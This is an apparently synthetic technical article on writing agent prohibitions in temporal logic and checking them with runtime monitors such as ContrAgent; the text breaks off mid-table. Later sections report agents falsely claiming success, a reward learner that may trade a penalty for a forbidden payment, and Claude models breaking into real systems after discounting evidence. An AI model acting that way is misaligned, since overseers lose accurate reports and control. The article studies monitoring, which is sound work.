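# Temporal-logic prohibitions for AI agents and what those agents can observe

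## Temporal specifications and the traces they judge

Temporal logic is a formal logic for statements whose truth depends on the order of events. Computer scientists adopted it in the late 1970s to specify concurrent programs, whose typical faults show up in sequences of states rather than in any single output. For example, two processes enter a section of code that only one may occupy, or a request waits forever. Roboticists have since used temporal logic to specify missions and no-go areas, and researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, have used it to define what earns a reward. Engineers now also write temporal rules for agents built on large language models. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to outside software to send a message, run a query or move money.

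Whether a payment breaks the rule "Never pay a supplier nobody has approved" depends on what happened before the payment. Temporal logic gives such a rule one exact meaning, so a program can check whether it has been broken.

Suppose an agent runs a company's payments for a year. It reads invoices, looks up suppliers, sends transfers and answers mail, and its owners have imposed three prohibitions:

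- R1: no payment to an unapproved payee.
- R2: no more than $50,000 to one payee in any 30 days without a second signature.
- R3: customer records must not reach outsiders by any route.

Temporal logic works well for rules like R1. R2 and R3 look just as clear in English but are much harder to write as formulas.

### Traces, propositions and labels

A temporal specification applies to a trace, the finite or infinite sequence of events or states in one run. Each position of the trace holds a set of atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at that step and contain no simpler statements. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example "The robot is in the lab". For the payment agent, "pay" could stand for "the agent sends a payment at this step".

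The labelling function turns the raw run into those sets. It is a map L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of situations the system can be in, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. Given a situation, it returns the propositions that are true there, and every proposition it leaves out counts as false. Each proposition has a grounding, the rule that determines when it counts as true in an actual run, and the labelling function applies that rule. The verdict depends only on the labels, so two runs with the same labels are the same trace to any formula, even if they affected people very differently.

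What a specification means also depends on what counts as a step. Tumova and colleagues describe several conventions for robots: a new step can start whenever the labels change, whenever the robot crosses into a new cell of a map, or at fixed time intervals. ContrAgent, a checker for language-model agents that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) built in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, treats each of the agent's actions as one step and records the tool's reply in the same step as the call. "A receipt at the next step" therefore means a receipt at the agent's next action under ContrAgent's convention, but a receipt within the next minute if the labels are read once a minute.

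### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), plus operators that refer to later positions of the trace. Only two of these operators need a definition of their own. Write the trace as σ = σ0 σ1 σ2 …, and write σ, i ⊨ φ when the formula φ holds at position i. Then:

- σ, i ⊨ p, for an atomic proposition p, exactly when p belongs to the set σi.
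- σ, i ⊨ X φ ("next φ") exactly when σ, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") exactly when ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

"Eventually φ", or F φ, abbreviates true U φ. "Always φ", or G φ, abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0. In the examples below, {} marks a step at which no proposition is true, and every trace continues with {} forever.

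| Operator | Formula | Satisfying trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G(pay → signed) | {pay, signed} {} {pay, signed} | {pay, signed} {pay} |
| Eventually | F report | {} {} {report} | {} {} {} |
| Next | pay → X receipt | {pay} {receipt} | {pay} {} {receipt} |
| Until | ¬pay U approved | {} {approved} {pay} | {} {pay} {approved} |

In the violating trace for "next", the receipt arrives one step late, and in the one for "until", the approval arrives only after the money has gone.

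People mostly write nested formulas. G(request → F response) requires that a response follow every request. GF p requires p to hold infinitely often, which suits patrols and backups, and FG p requires p to hold permanently from some point on. Swapping two symbols can change the meaning completely. In a tutorial, Tumova and colleagues give a formula for a robot that must, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor. The relevant part is printed as ¬G epoxy, which a robot satisfies by being off the epoxy at a single moment. The prohibition they describe is G ¬epoxy. Companies that write their own rules should expect to make the same mistake, since even specialists do.

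### Traces that end

LTL is defined on infinite traces, but the payment agent's year ends, and so do the runs studied in much of the work on planning and business processes. LTLf, the version for finite traces, keeps LTL's syntax but changes its meaning at the end of the trace. In De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, X φ holds at position i only if i is not the last position and φ holds at i+1, and the witness for "until" must occur no later than the last position.

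That small change has some surprising results. G(pay → X receipt) is false if the agent makes a payment at the last step of the year, because there is no next step at which "receipt" could hold. On infinite traces, GF reconciled means that the agent reconciles the accounts over and over. On a finite trace, it means only that "reconciled" holds at the last step. That step lies ahead of every earlier one, so one reconciliation there satisfies the formula for the whole year. FG reconciled means the same thing on a finite trace. An owner who copied GF from a robotics textbook to require monthly reconciliations would therefore require only one, on 31 December.

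Plain prohibitions survive the move intact. G ¬epoxy means "at no step" whether the steps run out or not.

### Signals and scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses numerical signals, which preserve the quantities that true-or-false labels discard. Its atoms are threshold conditions, such as "the balance minus 20 is at least zero", and its operators have time intervals. For example, F[1,3] φ means that φ holds at some time between 1 and 3 units from now.

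STL also scores each run by how far it is from the boundary between satisfaction and violation. The score's name is robustness, and Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, compute it with these rules:

- A threshold x ≥ 0 scores the value of x at that time.
- ¬φ scores the negative of φ's score.
- φ ∧ ψ scores the smaller of the two scores.
- "Always" over an interval scores the minimum over the interval, and "eventually" scores the maximum.
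- For φ U ψ, take each moment in the interval as a candidate for ψ, note the smaller of ψ's score there and φ's lowest score up to there, and keep the best candidate.

Suppose the payment account's closing balances on five successive days are $60,000, $45,000, $30,000, $42,000 and $55,000. The table gives each day's margin against three rules and the score of the whole series, evaluated from day 0.

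| Rule | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at least 20 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 22 | 35 | min = 10 |
| Always at least 35 | 25 | 10 | −5 | 7 | 20 | min = −5 |
| At least 50 at some time from day 1 to day 3 | | −5 | −20 | −8 | | max = −5 |

The account recovers to 55 on day 4, one day too late to satisfy the last rule. If the window extended to day 4, the score would be 5.

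Donzé and colleagues prove that a positive score guarantees satisfaction and a negative score guarantees violation. They also prove that the size of a positive score is a tolerance. The series scores 10 against the floor of 20, so any other series that stays within less than 10 of it at every moment also stays above the floor. The score depends only on the worst moment, so an account that falls to 30 once and an account that stays at 30 all week both score 10. STL adds little to R1, because approval is either given or not, with no margin to measure.

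### Safety, liveness and the formula for R1

Some rules can only fail at an identifiable moment, and others can only fail by never coming true. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, defines a safety property as one whose violation a finite portion of the execution reveals, even if the execution is infinite. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied the matching definition for the other kind. They treat a property P as a set of infinite traces (if a run terminates, they repeat its final state forever). Then:

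- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix whatsoever has some continuation that lies in P.

G ¬epoxy is a safety property, since one step onto the epoxy violates it permanently. F report is a liveness property, since the report could still come after any finite delay. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, let S be the set of traces whose every prefix can be extended to a trace in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain the traces in P together with all traces outside S. The intersection of S and L is then P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix can be extended to a trace in P, that trace is in L.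 Otherwise, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

The theorem earns its keep on R1. The obvious formula for one payee is ¬pay U approved, and Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their own example of a mixture. The formula combines "no payment before approval", a safety property, with "approval eventually comes", a liveness property. The company wants only the prohibition. It has no duty to approve everybody who sends an invoice, and an agent that never pays an unapproved stranger has done nothing wrong. So the liveness half has to go. With propositions pay(v) and approved(v) for each payee v, R1 becomes

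(¬pay(v) U approved(v)) ∨ G ¬pay(v)

Either no payment to v happens until somebody approves v, or no payment to v ever happens. Logicians call this "weak until". The same rule can also be written in terms of the past, as G(pay(v) → P approved(v)), where P means "now or at some earlier step". Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, prefer past-time formulas for monitoring because their truth at any moment depends only on what has already happened. The past form, which requires that an approval already exist whenever a payment goes out, is probably also easier for people drafting rules to get right.

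The formula assumes that the list of payees is fixed in advance, because LTL needs a separate copy of the formula for each payee. But a real business would add new payees every week.

### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor is a program that reads a run as it unfolds and reports violation, satisfaction or no verdict yet. For R1 it is tiny, and its construction follows from the meaning of "until". At any step, the weak-until formula holds exactly when

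- approved(v) holds now, or
- pay(v) does not hold now and the same formula holds from the next step on.

So after each step only three situations are possible. Either an approval has come and nothing remains to check, or a payment has come first and the violation is permanent, or neither has happened and the original formula still has to be checked. Each situation becomes a state of a finite automaton, which starts in "waiting", the state where neither has happened.

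| State | On approved(v) | On pay(v) without approved(v) | On neither | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | cleared | violated | waiting | none yet |
| cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared | satisfied |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

On the trace {} {approved(v)} {pay(v)} the automaton goes from "waiting" to "cleared" and stays there. On {} {pay(v)} {approved(v)} it reaches "violated" at the second step and stays there despite the later approval. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses automata like this, with an output on every state, as the standard form of a monitor, and shows that their definite verdicts never change. If the company can withdraw approvals, the rule changes, and "cleared" needs an edge back to "waiting". "Cleared" can then no longer output "satisfied", because a later payment might still break the rule.

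Algorithms do the same kind of translation for larger formulas. Xiao and colleagues compile LTLf rules for language-model agents into deterministic finite automata, and one of their examples, a refund policy that requires approval before a refund, closely resembles R1. Their tool can place the automaton between the agent and its tools and block the first call that would make a violation permanent. It can also replay the automaton over a log afterwards. For safety properties, they prove that the replay finds a violation in a complete trace exactly when the online version would have found one at some prefix, provided that the conditions the rule assumes about the agent's surroundings held.

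Full LTL on infinite traces needs Büchi automata, which accept a trace if the run visits certain states infinitely often. Tumova and colleagues note that such an automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, though in practice it is usually much smaller than that. No one can observe infinitely many visits, and for some formulas, such as GF p, no finite prefix is enough to determine whether the trace satisfies the formula.

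### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually wants a numerical reward to train on, and an automaton can supply that as well. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite automaton with a set of states U, an initial state u0, a set of terminal states F, a function δu that picks the next state from the current state and the propositions now true, and a function δr that outputs the reward. In the general version, δr outputs a reward function for each state. In the simple version, which is enough here, it outputs a number for each combination of state and true propositions. The labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P labels each transition, which consists of the old environment state, the action and the new environment state.

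The running example is a robot in a grid of offices. The machine stays in u0 until the robot picks up coffee, then moves to u1. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u1, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the episode ends with no reward. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, which an ordinary reward function of the robot's position alone could not express. The learner therefore has to choose its actions based on both the environment state and the machine state.

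For R1, the reward machine needs only the monitor's three states and a reward of, say, −100 on the move from "waiting" to "violated". A gate stops the forbidden payment, but a reward machine only penalizes it, so a learner may still make the payment if it gains enough reward elsewhere. The designer can raise the penalty or end the episode at the violation, but has to work out whether that is enough to deter the payment.

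Reward machines are somewhat more expressive than LTLf. They can distinguish histories by any regular expression, the kind of pattern that finite automata recognise, while LTLf can express only some of these patterns. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the trace has even length", which can be written as a regular expression but not as an LTLf formula. Neither reward machines nor LTLf can count without an upper bound.

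### What stands in the way of R2 and R3

R2 limits a sum of money over a moving window. A proposition such as pay(v) carries neither an amount nor a date, and in LTL "next" counts steps, whatever the calendar does. An automaton could in principle remember every payment that still falls inside the window, but it would need a separate state for each combination of amounts and dates. STL comes closer. If some program outside the logic maintains a signal total(v), the money sent to v in the last 30 days, then R2 for that payee is roughly

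G(total(v) ≤ 50,000 ∨ second_signature(v))

The program that computes the signal now does all the arithmetic, so the formula is only as reliable as that program. Writing the formula also raises two questions that were easy to miss in the English. One is whether a second signature covers a single payment or every payment in the window. The other is whether a signature is good enough if it arrives the day after the limit was passed. The owners probably have answers in mind, but the sentence they wrote doesn't give them.

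R3 has a different problem because it covers any route the data might take. A first attempt, G ¬(send_outside ∧ contains_record), would catch an agent that attaches the customer database to an email, but it could miss a leak that happens in stages. Suppose the agent copies some customer records into a spreadsheet for its own use in March, condenses the spreadsheet into a paragraph of notes in April, and pastes the notes into a message to a supplier in May. The May message may contain no string that appears in any customer record, so inspecting that step alone won't make "contains_record" true. The proposition would have to depend on provenance, the recorded history of where a piece of data came from, and somebody would have to keep that history through every copy and summary.

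On a strict reading, R3 is a condition on how runs relate to each other. "Outsiders learn nothing about the customers" means that if the customer records had been different and everything else the same, outsiders should have seen the same messages. Bollig points out that information-flow requirements can take this form. Such conditions are called hyperproperties because they relate several executions to one another. An LTL formula is evaluated on each trace separately, so it could forbid particular leaks but could not express this comparison.

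### The assumption that the labels are right

LTL, STL and reward machines all assume that the labels are correct and complete. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine's input at each step as exactly the set of propositions that are true in the environment, and they describe these propositions as events the agent can detect. Bollig lists a single observer who sees every proposition among the standard assumptions of classical runtime verification. STL likewise takes the signal as given. Unlike the other two, it has a robustness score that allows for measurement errors smaller than the margin, but this doesn't help when an event is missing from the signal.

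Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that earlier frameworks for reward machines and similar specifications traditionally ignored uncertainty about whether a proposition is true. In the driving problems that Hoxha and colleagues study, the rules concern distances and speeds, but the monitor receives only images.

The assumption can also fail for a payment agent, whose events arrive as software calls rather than camera images. Suppose that in June the company gives the agent a corporate card, but nobody updates the labelling function to treat card purchases as payments. The agent then buys from an unapproved supplier. The label for that step is {}, so the automaton for R1 stays in "waiting" and reports no violation for the rest of the year.

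## Whether a proposition refers to the world, the record or the agent's belief

The monitor did not detect the card purchase because the labelling function did not label it as a payment. "Approved" can cause problems even when the labelling function makes no mistakes, because the owners may never have decided what the word refers to.

### One formula, three demands

Suppose the company can withdraw approvals. R1 then becomes G(pay(v) → approved(v)), where approved(v) is true only while an approval of v is in force. The proposition has at least three plausible groundings:

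- World: somebody with the authority to approve v has done so and has not withdrawn the approval.
- Record: the log holds an approval entry for v and no later withdrawal entry.
- Belief: the agent believes that v has a valid approval.

Here are three days on which they come apart.

| Day | What happens | World | Record | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The finance director approves v, a clerk logs the approval, and the agent reads the entry | true | true | true |
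| Tuesday | The director withdraws the approval by phone, and the agent then pays v | false | true | true |
| Wednesday | The clerk logs the withdrawal, and the agent, working from Monday's notes, pays v again | false | false | true |

Under the same formula, the agent broke R1 twice if "approved" refers to the world, once if it refers to the record, and never if it refers to the agent's belief.

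If a proposition refers to the record, the rule must also specify which date counts. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) separates valid time, when a fact is true in the world, from record time, when the system learned the fact. The withdrawal has a valid time of Tuesday and a record time of Wednesday. An auditor reading the log on Thursday will count Tuesday's payment as a violation by valid time but as compliant by record time. The auditor can do both checks only if the log keeps both dates.

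Published definitions tend not to specify what their propositions refer to. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property as a temporal formula over propositions "derived from the action–state sequence". The state in that sequence could be the actual state of the company's affairs or the state that the agent's tools reported.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined runs in which agents used tools to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that the agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts accurately recorded that the agent had set the value, but they were poor evidence that the value was right. Likewise, if the payment agent files approvals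 itself, the log could hold a genuine entry for the wrong supplier.

Errors in the record can also cause events in the world. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues froze runs just after a database write and gave some of them a false receipt reporting that the write had failed. When the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of the runs continued after a false receipt, compared with 4% after a true one. If the row were a payment, the supplier would be paid twice. The false receipt stated outright that no data had changed, which may explain part of the gap between the two rates.

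### A test for what a view can express

Some prohibitions can be stated under one grounding but not under another. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, give an exact test for this. Their robot has a set X of states, a set U of actions and a set Y of observations. All three sets are finite in the results about formulas. The function f(x, u) gives the states that can follow when the robot takes action u in state x, and h(x, u, x′) gives the observations it may receive on the way to x′. X₀ is the set of possible starting states.

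A complete trace is an infinite sequence

ω = (x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, …)

that starts in X₀ and obeys f and h. Ω is the set of all complete traces, and a task T is any subset of Ω. For a prohibition, T is the set of runs that it allows.

A condenser is a function c that maps each complete trace to some other description, usually a poorer one. The condensers that matter here correspond to the three groundings:

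- The state view keeps only x₁, x₂, …
- The action–observation view keeps only u₁, y₁, u₂, y₂, …
- The belief view gives a sequence of sets, each containing the states that the robot cannot yet rule out. The sets start from X₀. After action u and observation y, the new set contains every x′ that the robot could have reached from some state in the old set by taking u and receiving y.

The action–observation view is an idealised record, a log that omits nothing from the observation stream. The belief view is an idealised version of the agent's belief, containing what a perfect reasoner would conclude from that log.

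T is posable under c when c⁻¹(c(T)) = T. Here c(T) is the set of descriptions of the allowed runs, and c⁻¹(c(T)) is the set of all runs in Ω that have one of those descriptions. This second set always contains the allowed runs. If it also contains a forbidden run, that run has the same description as some allowed run, so no rule written in terms of c can allow one and forbid the other. Sakçak and colleagues prove that an LTL formula over any of these views always expresses a task that is posable under that view, so no formula over a view can express a task that is unposable under it.

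### The corridor with no sensor

Take a corridor of ten cells, numbered from the left. The robot moves Left or Right by one cell and stays put if a wall is in the way. It may start anywhere and has no sensor. The prohibition is "never be in cell 1", which is G ¬x₁ over states, with x₁ now standing for "the robot is in cell 1". (Sakçak and colleagues use the opposite task, visiting cell 1. A task is posable exactly when its complement is, so the result is the same.)

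Two robots both move Right, Left, Right, Left and so on forever.

| Start | Cells visited | Verdict | Belief after each Right | Belief after each Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, … | forbidden | any of 2–10 | any of 1–9 |
| Cell 2 | 2, 3, 2, 3, … | allowed | any of 2–10 | any of 1–9 |

The two runs have the same actions, no observations and the same beliefs, so they are indistinguishable in both the action–observation view and the belief view. The rule can be written over states with four symbols, but it cannot be written in either of the other two views.

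A designer can still impose a stricter rule that can be checked from the robot's log alone, by removing from T every run that has the same description as a forbidden run. The remaining runs form the largest posable set inside T. In this corridor no runs remain, because any sequence of moves might have started in cell 1. If the prohibition applies only after the first move, some runs remain, such as moving Right forever. But the stricter rule forbids "Right, Left" even to a robot that started in cell 9 and never came near cell 1. When a rule about the log replaces a rule about the world, it often forbids runs that the original rule allows.

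### The sensor with the unreliable sign

If the robot's sensor returns the number of its cell but may get the sign wrong, it reads either 4 or −4 in cell 4. The prohibition "no negative reading ever appears" is easy to write over observations as G ¬(y = −1 ∨ … ∨ y = −10), where y is the reading.

Propositions about states cannot distinguish a reading of 4 from a reading of −4 when a robot moves from cell 3 to cell 4, because the robot passes through the same states in both cases. Propositions about the robot's belief cannot distinguish them either, since both readings leave cell 4 as the only possibility.

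An office rule can refer to a record rather than to the event it reports. "Do not retry a payment after the bank returns an error message" applies once the bank returns the message, whether or not the payment failed. A formula about the bank's accounts could not express this rule unless the designer counted the message as part of the state.

### Which combinations can occur

Sakçak and colleagues consider the combinations of views in which a task might or might not have an LTL formula, except the one where it has none in any view.

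| States | Actions and observations | Beliefs | Can such a task exist? | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no | Beliefs depend only on actions and observations |
| no | yes | no | yes | No negative reading ever appears |
| no | yes | yes | yes | An unclear light sensor finally gives a clear reading, which settles where the robot is |
| yes | no | no | yes | Never be in cell 1, with no sensor |
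| yes | no | yes | no | Beliefs depend only on actions and observations |
| yes | yes | no | listed as no, but see below | First move is Right, on a ring |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | Keep returning to a goal, with a perfect goal detector |

The lines with "yes" for beliefs and "no" for actions and observations fail because two runs with the same actions and observations also produce the same beliefs. In both runs, the robot starts from the same set X₀ and updates it in the same way. Any rule that separates runs by their beliefs therefore also separates them by their actions and observations. Sakçak and colleagues show that every LTL formula over beliefs likewise has an equivalent over actions and observations.

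The published proof for the sixth line, however, has a gap. It takes an allowed run and a forbidden run with the same beliefs, combines the states of one with the actions and observations of the other, and assumes that the result is a possible run, which it may not be. Suppose a robot with no sensor starts at an unknown position in a ring of ten cells, under the rule "the first move must be Right". The rule is easy to write over actions, and also over states, because the first two cells reveal the direction. But the belief view cannot express it, because the robot's belief is "any of the ten cells" before and after every move. The combined run in the proof would have the robot move clockwise on the action Left, which f does not allow. Tasks of this kind therefore exist, and only two of the three lines said to be impossible are.

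If the payment agent opens the same customer file a second time, it may learn nothing new, and its beliefs about the customer will stay the same. A company that wants to forbid needless lookups therefore has to write the rule about the agent's actions rather than its beliefs.

### When the list of possible runs is incomplete

The test needs Ω, which requires complete lists of states, actions and observations, and correct functions f and h. Nobody can draw up those lists for an agent that reads free text and meets new suppliers every week.

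A wrong h is especially damaging. In the last line of the table, a perfect detector reads 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, so "keep returning to the goal" is posable over observations. If the detector can stick at 1, the task is no longer posable. A robot that turns on the spot forever in the goal produces the same log as one that does so outside the goal with a stuck detector, but only the first meets the requirement.

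In the state and action–observation views, adding runs to the model can destroy posability but never create it, because runs that already shared a description still share it. The negative results therefore carry over to an open world, but a positive result can fail if the model left out a run.

The test also compares whole infinite runs, so it doesn't distinguish what the agent has observed so far from what it will observe later. A letter that arrives next year and reveals that a supplier was never approved would count as an observation, though it comes too late to stop the payment. (Diagnosability concerns whether such evidence is certain to arrive eventually.) An agent has to decide with the information it has when it acts, and *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) analyses what that requires.

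In Moses's framework, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds at every point, in every possible run, that the agent cannot distinguish from its current situation. By the theorem, if φ must hold whenever an agent takes an action, and the agent's local information fully determines whether it takes that action, then the agent must know φ whenever it does so. If it took the action without knowing φ, then φ would be false in some situation it could not distinguish from its current one. It would take the action there too, and break the rule.

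Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. When it loses contact with the bank, it refuses Alice, even though she has enough. The rule depends only on her balance, but the machine can't be sure of complying unless it knows that balance. The payment agent is in the same position if R1 is read as a rule about the world.

Some logics can express the stronger requirement directly. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) builds on KLTL, which adds a knowledge operator K to LTL. K φ is true when φ holds on every run prefix that has the same length as the current one and looks the same to the agent. In KLTL, the requirement is G(pay(v) → K approved(v)).

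In an open world, it is very hard for the agent to meet the requirement that it know a payee is approved. Moses points out that a lamp's switch being on guarantees a lit lamp only if no possible run contains a burnt-out bulb. For the payment agent, there is nearly always a possible run in which the director withdrew the approval by phone five minutes ago. On a strict reading, the agent therefore almost never knows that anyone is approved, so it can almost never pay. The owners can instead write the rule about the log, or let the agent act on strong but fallible beliefs.

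### Beliefs that come in degrees

A rule about fallible beliefs has to handle ignorance. "The agent does not believe that v is approved" and "the agent believes that v is not approved" are different conditions, but a true-or-false label cannot distinguish them. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) replaces the label with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. The opinion also includes a base rate a, the probability assumed in the absence of evidence.

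With r observations in favour, s against and a prior weight W, usually 2, the opinion is

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W),

and the expected probability is b + a·u. Take a base rate of 0.5. An agent with no evidence about a supplier has the opinion (0, 0, 1). An agent with ten observations on each side has roughly (0.45, 0.45, 0.09). Both have an expected probability of 0.5, but the first agent should look the supplier up and the second should ask why its sources conflict.

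Subjective LTL has "next", "eventually" and "always" but no "until", so it can express G(pay(v) → approved(v)) but not the original weak-until form of R1. "Always" also has a different meaning, because the monitor merges the opinions from successive steps into one opinion about a lasting hypothesis, such as "the situation is safe". The user chooses the merging rule and the threshold for a verdict.

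The choice of rule for merging opinions can change whether a property holds or is refuted. Herd and colleagues generated an artificial series of 80 opinions about the proposition "safe", in which confidence started high, dropped suddenly and then recovered. They counted "always safe" as refuted if the merged belief fell below 0.8. The property held under two of their merging rules, cumulative fusion and constraint fusion, but was refuted under a third, which balances agreement against conflict. They tested the method only on artificial series like this one.

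Merging suits a question like "is there an obstacle ahead?", where repeated observations concern the same object, but it is a poor fit for most prohibitions. Suppose an agent makes 99 payments to approved suppliers and then one to an unapproved supplier, and each payment counts as one observation. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence and gives a belief of 99/102, or about 0.97, in "every payment went to an approved supplier", even though the last payment violated the prohibition. Herd and colleagues also mention treating each step as a separate event, which would suit R1 better, but they do not develop this reading.

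### What a rule about beliefs protects

A rule about an agent's beliefs limits violations in the world to a measurable degree if those beliefs are accurate. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) defines belief as the correct probability given everything the agent has observed. Zamir and Moses prove that the agent's average belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ holds when it acts, under an independence condition that they expect to hold in most practical cases. So if the payment agent's average belief in "approved" is 0.99 when it pays, about 1% of its payments go to unapproved suppliers.

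They also prove that if φ holds with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent's belief in φ is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, this means that for R1 to hold on 99.99% of payments, the agent must be at least 99% confident on at least 99% of them.

Their example shows why someone might want a rule about an agent's beliefs as well as a target for what happens in the world. Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost, and then fires. Bob fires if he has received at least one, so they fire together 99% of the time, which easily meets a 95% target. But if both messages get lost and Bob's reply of "No" gets through, Alice fires even though she is certain that Bob won't. A payment agent could likewise meet a 95% target while occasionally paying a supplier it knows is unapproved, which a rule about its beliefs would prohibit.

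A rule about an agent's beliefs depends on those beliefs being accurate. If an agent is 99% confident about every payment but right about only 80% of them, it can obey a rule that requires 99% confidence and still make 200 bad payments in every thousand.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Suppose the rule had been "never attack a system that you believe to be real". To the extent that the models believed their instructions, they would have complied with the rule and still broken into the systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A rule that refers only to beliefs gives an agent no reason to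 take such evidence seriously, and training an agent to follow the rule may even teach it not to look for that evidence.

A monitor also needs a way to find out what the agent believes, and the agent's own statements are a weak guide to the facts. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that in 616 of them the agent's last message claimed a success that had not happened. These false claims appeared in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Whether the agents believed their claims is unknown. A monitor that treated these claims as the agent's beliefs would have labelled "done" as true in all 616 runs.

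For R1, the owners could also require the agent to look up the supplier's approval immediately before each payment and pay only if the log shows an approval in force. This rule concerns only actions and observations, so the log is enough to check it. It would have stopped Wednesday's payment, which the agent made using Monday's notes although the withdrawal was already in the log. Tuesday's payment would still have gone through, because the director had reported the withdrawal by phone and the clerk had not yet logged it.

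## Propositions read from tool-call records

Most monitors for language-model agents turn every rule into a rule about tool calls, as the lookup requirement does for R1. Their propositions are exact tests on the tool names, arguments and return values in the log. These tests don't require a model's judgment, and the same log always produces the same verdict.

### From events to a verdict

ContrAgent starts from a history of everything that crosses the boundary between the agent and its surroundings: inputs to the model, text the model writes, tool calls and tool results. It also stores context facts, such as the caller's identity, and running counters. Only the agent's own actions take up positions in the trace.

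Xiao and colleagues call their propositions interaction predicates. Each is a fixed function of the current action, the stored state and a parameter that the rule's writer chooses. Structural predicates test for an event or a pattern:

- Call(T): the agent calls tool T.
- ArgHas(T, f, p): argument f of the call matches pattern p.
- OutHas(T, p): the tool's result matches pattern p.
- Perm(Q): the caller holds permission Q.

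Numeric predicates compare a quantity with a bound, as in Num(send_payment, amount) ≤ 5,000. Any counting happens inside the predicate, so the automaton stays finite.

A rule is a contract with two formulas, an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption specifies what the environment must supply and may use only predicates whose values the environment determines, such as tool results and permissions. The guarantee specifies what the agent must do. A run satisfies the contract if the assumption fails or the guarantee holds.

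Suppose the payment agent's contract for one supplier guarantees that the agent makes no payment before an approval lookup returns "approved" and no payment above $5,000. The contract assumes that the lookup service never returns an error. A morning's events might look like this.

| Event | Position in the trace | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice arrives by mail | none | Updates its context |
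| The agent looks up the supplier | 1 | Sets Call(check_approval) to true |
| The service returns "approved" | still 1 | Sets OutHas(check_approval, "approved") to true |
| The agent proposes a payment of $8,000 | 2, then removed | Finds the amount too high and blocks the call |
| The agent proposes a payment of $4,000 | 2 | Lets the payment through |
| The bank returns a receipt | still 2 | Adds the receipt to the payment's entry |

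The tests match strings exactly, but they can still be wrong about approvals. For example, "not approved" contains the pattern "approved", so a carelessly written predicate would let the payment through after a refusal.

ContrAgent stores the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied and rewrites it after every event, so the work per event doesn't grow with the length of the run. This avoids building each formula's full automaton. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent a message that names the contract and, where possible, suggests a next step. The owners can also have it substitute a safer call or ask a human. Some duties, such as "send a confirmation after every refund", can't fail until the run ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of these at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does nothing.

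ContrAgent gives separate verdicts on the agent and its environment when it scores a finished log. In the example, if the assumption failed at any point, the final verdict doesn't record a contract violation by the agent, even if the agent made a forbidden payment before the failure. A company that assumes too much of its lookup service could therefore miss bad runs unless somebody also reads the verdict on the environment.

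### What the contracts caught

Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. Each task has a written procedure that either permits or forbids the requested action. They used 40 tasks per domain and ran the agent on gemini-2.5-flash.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
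| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
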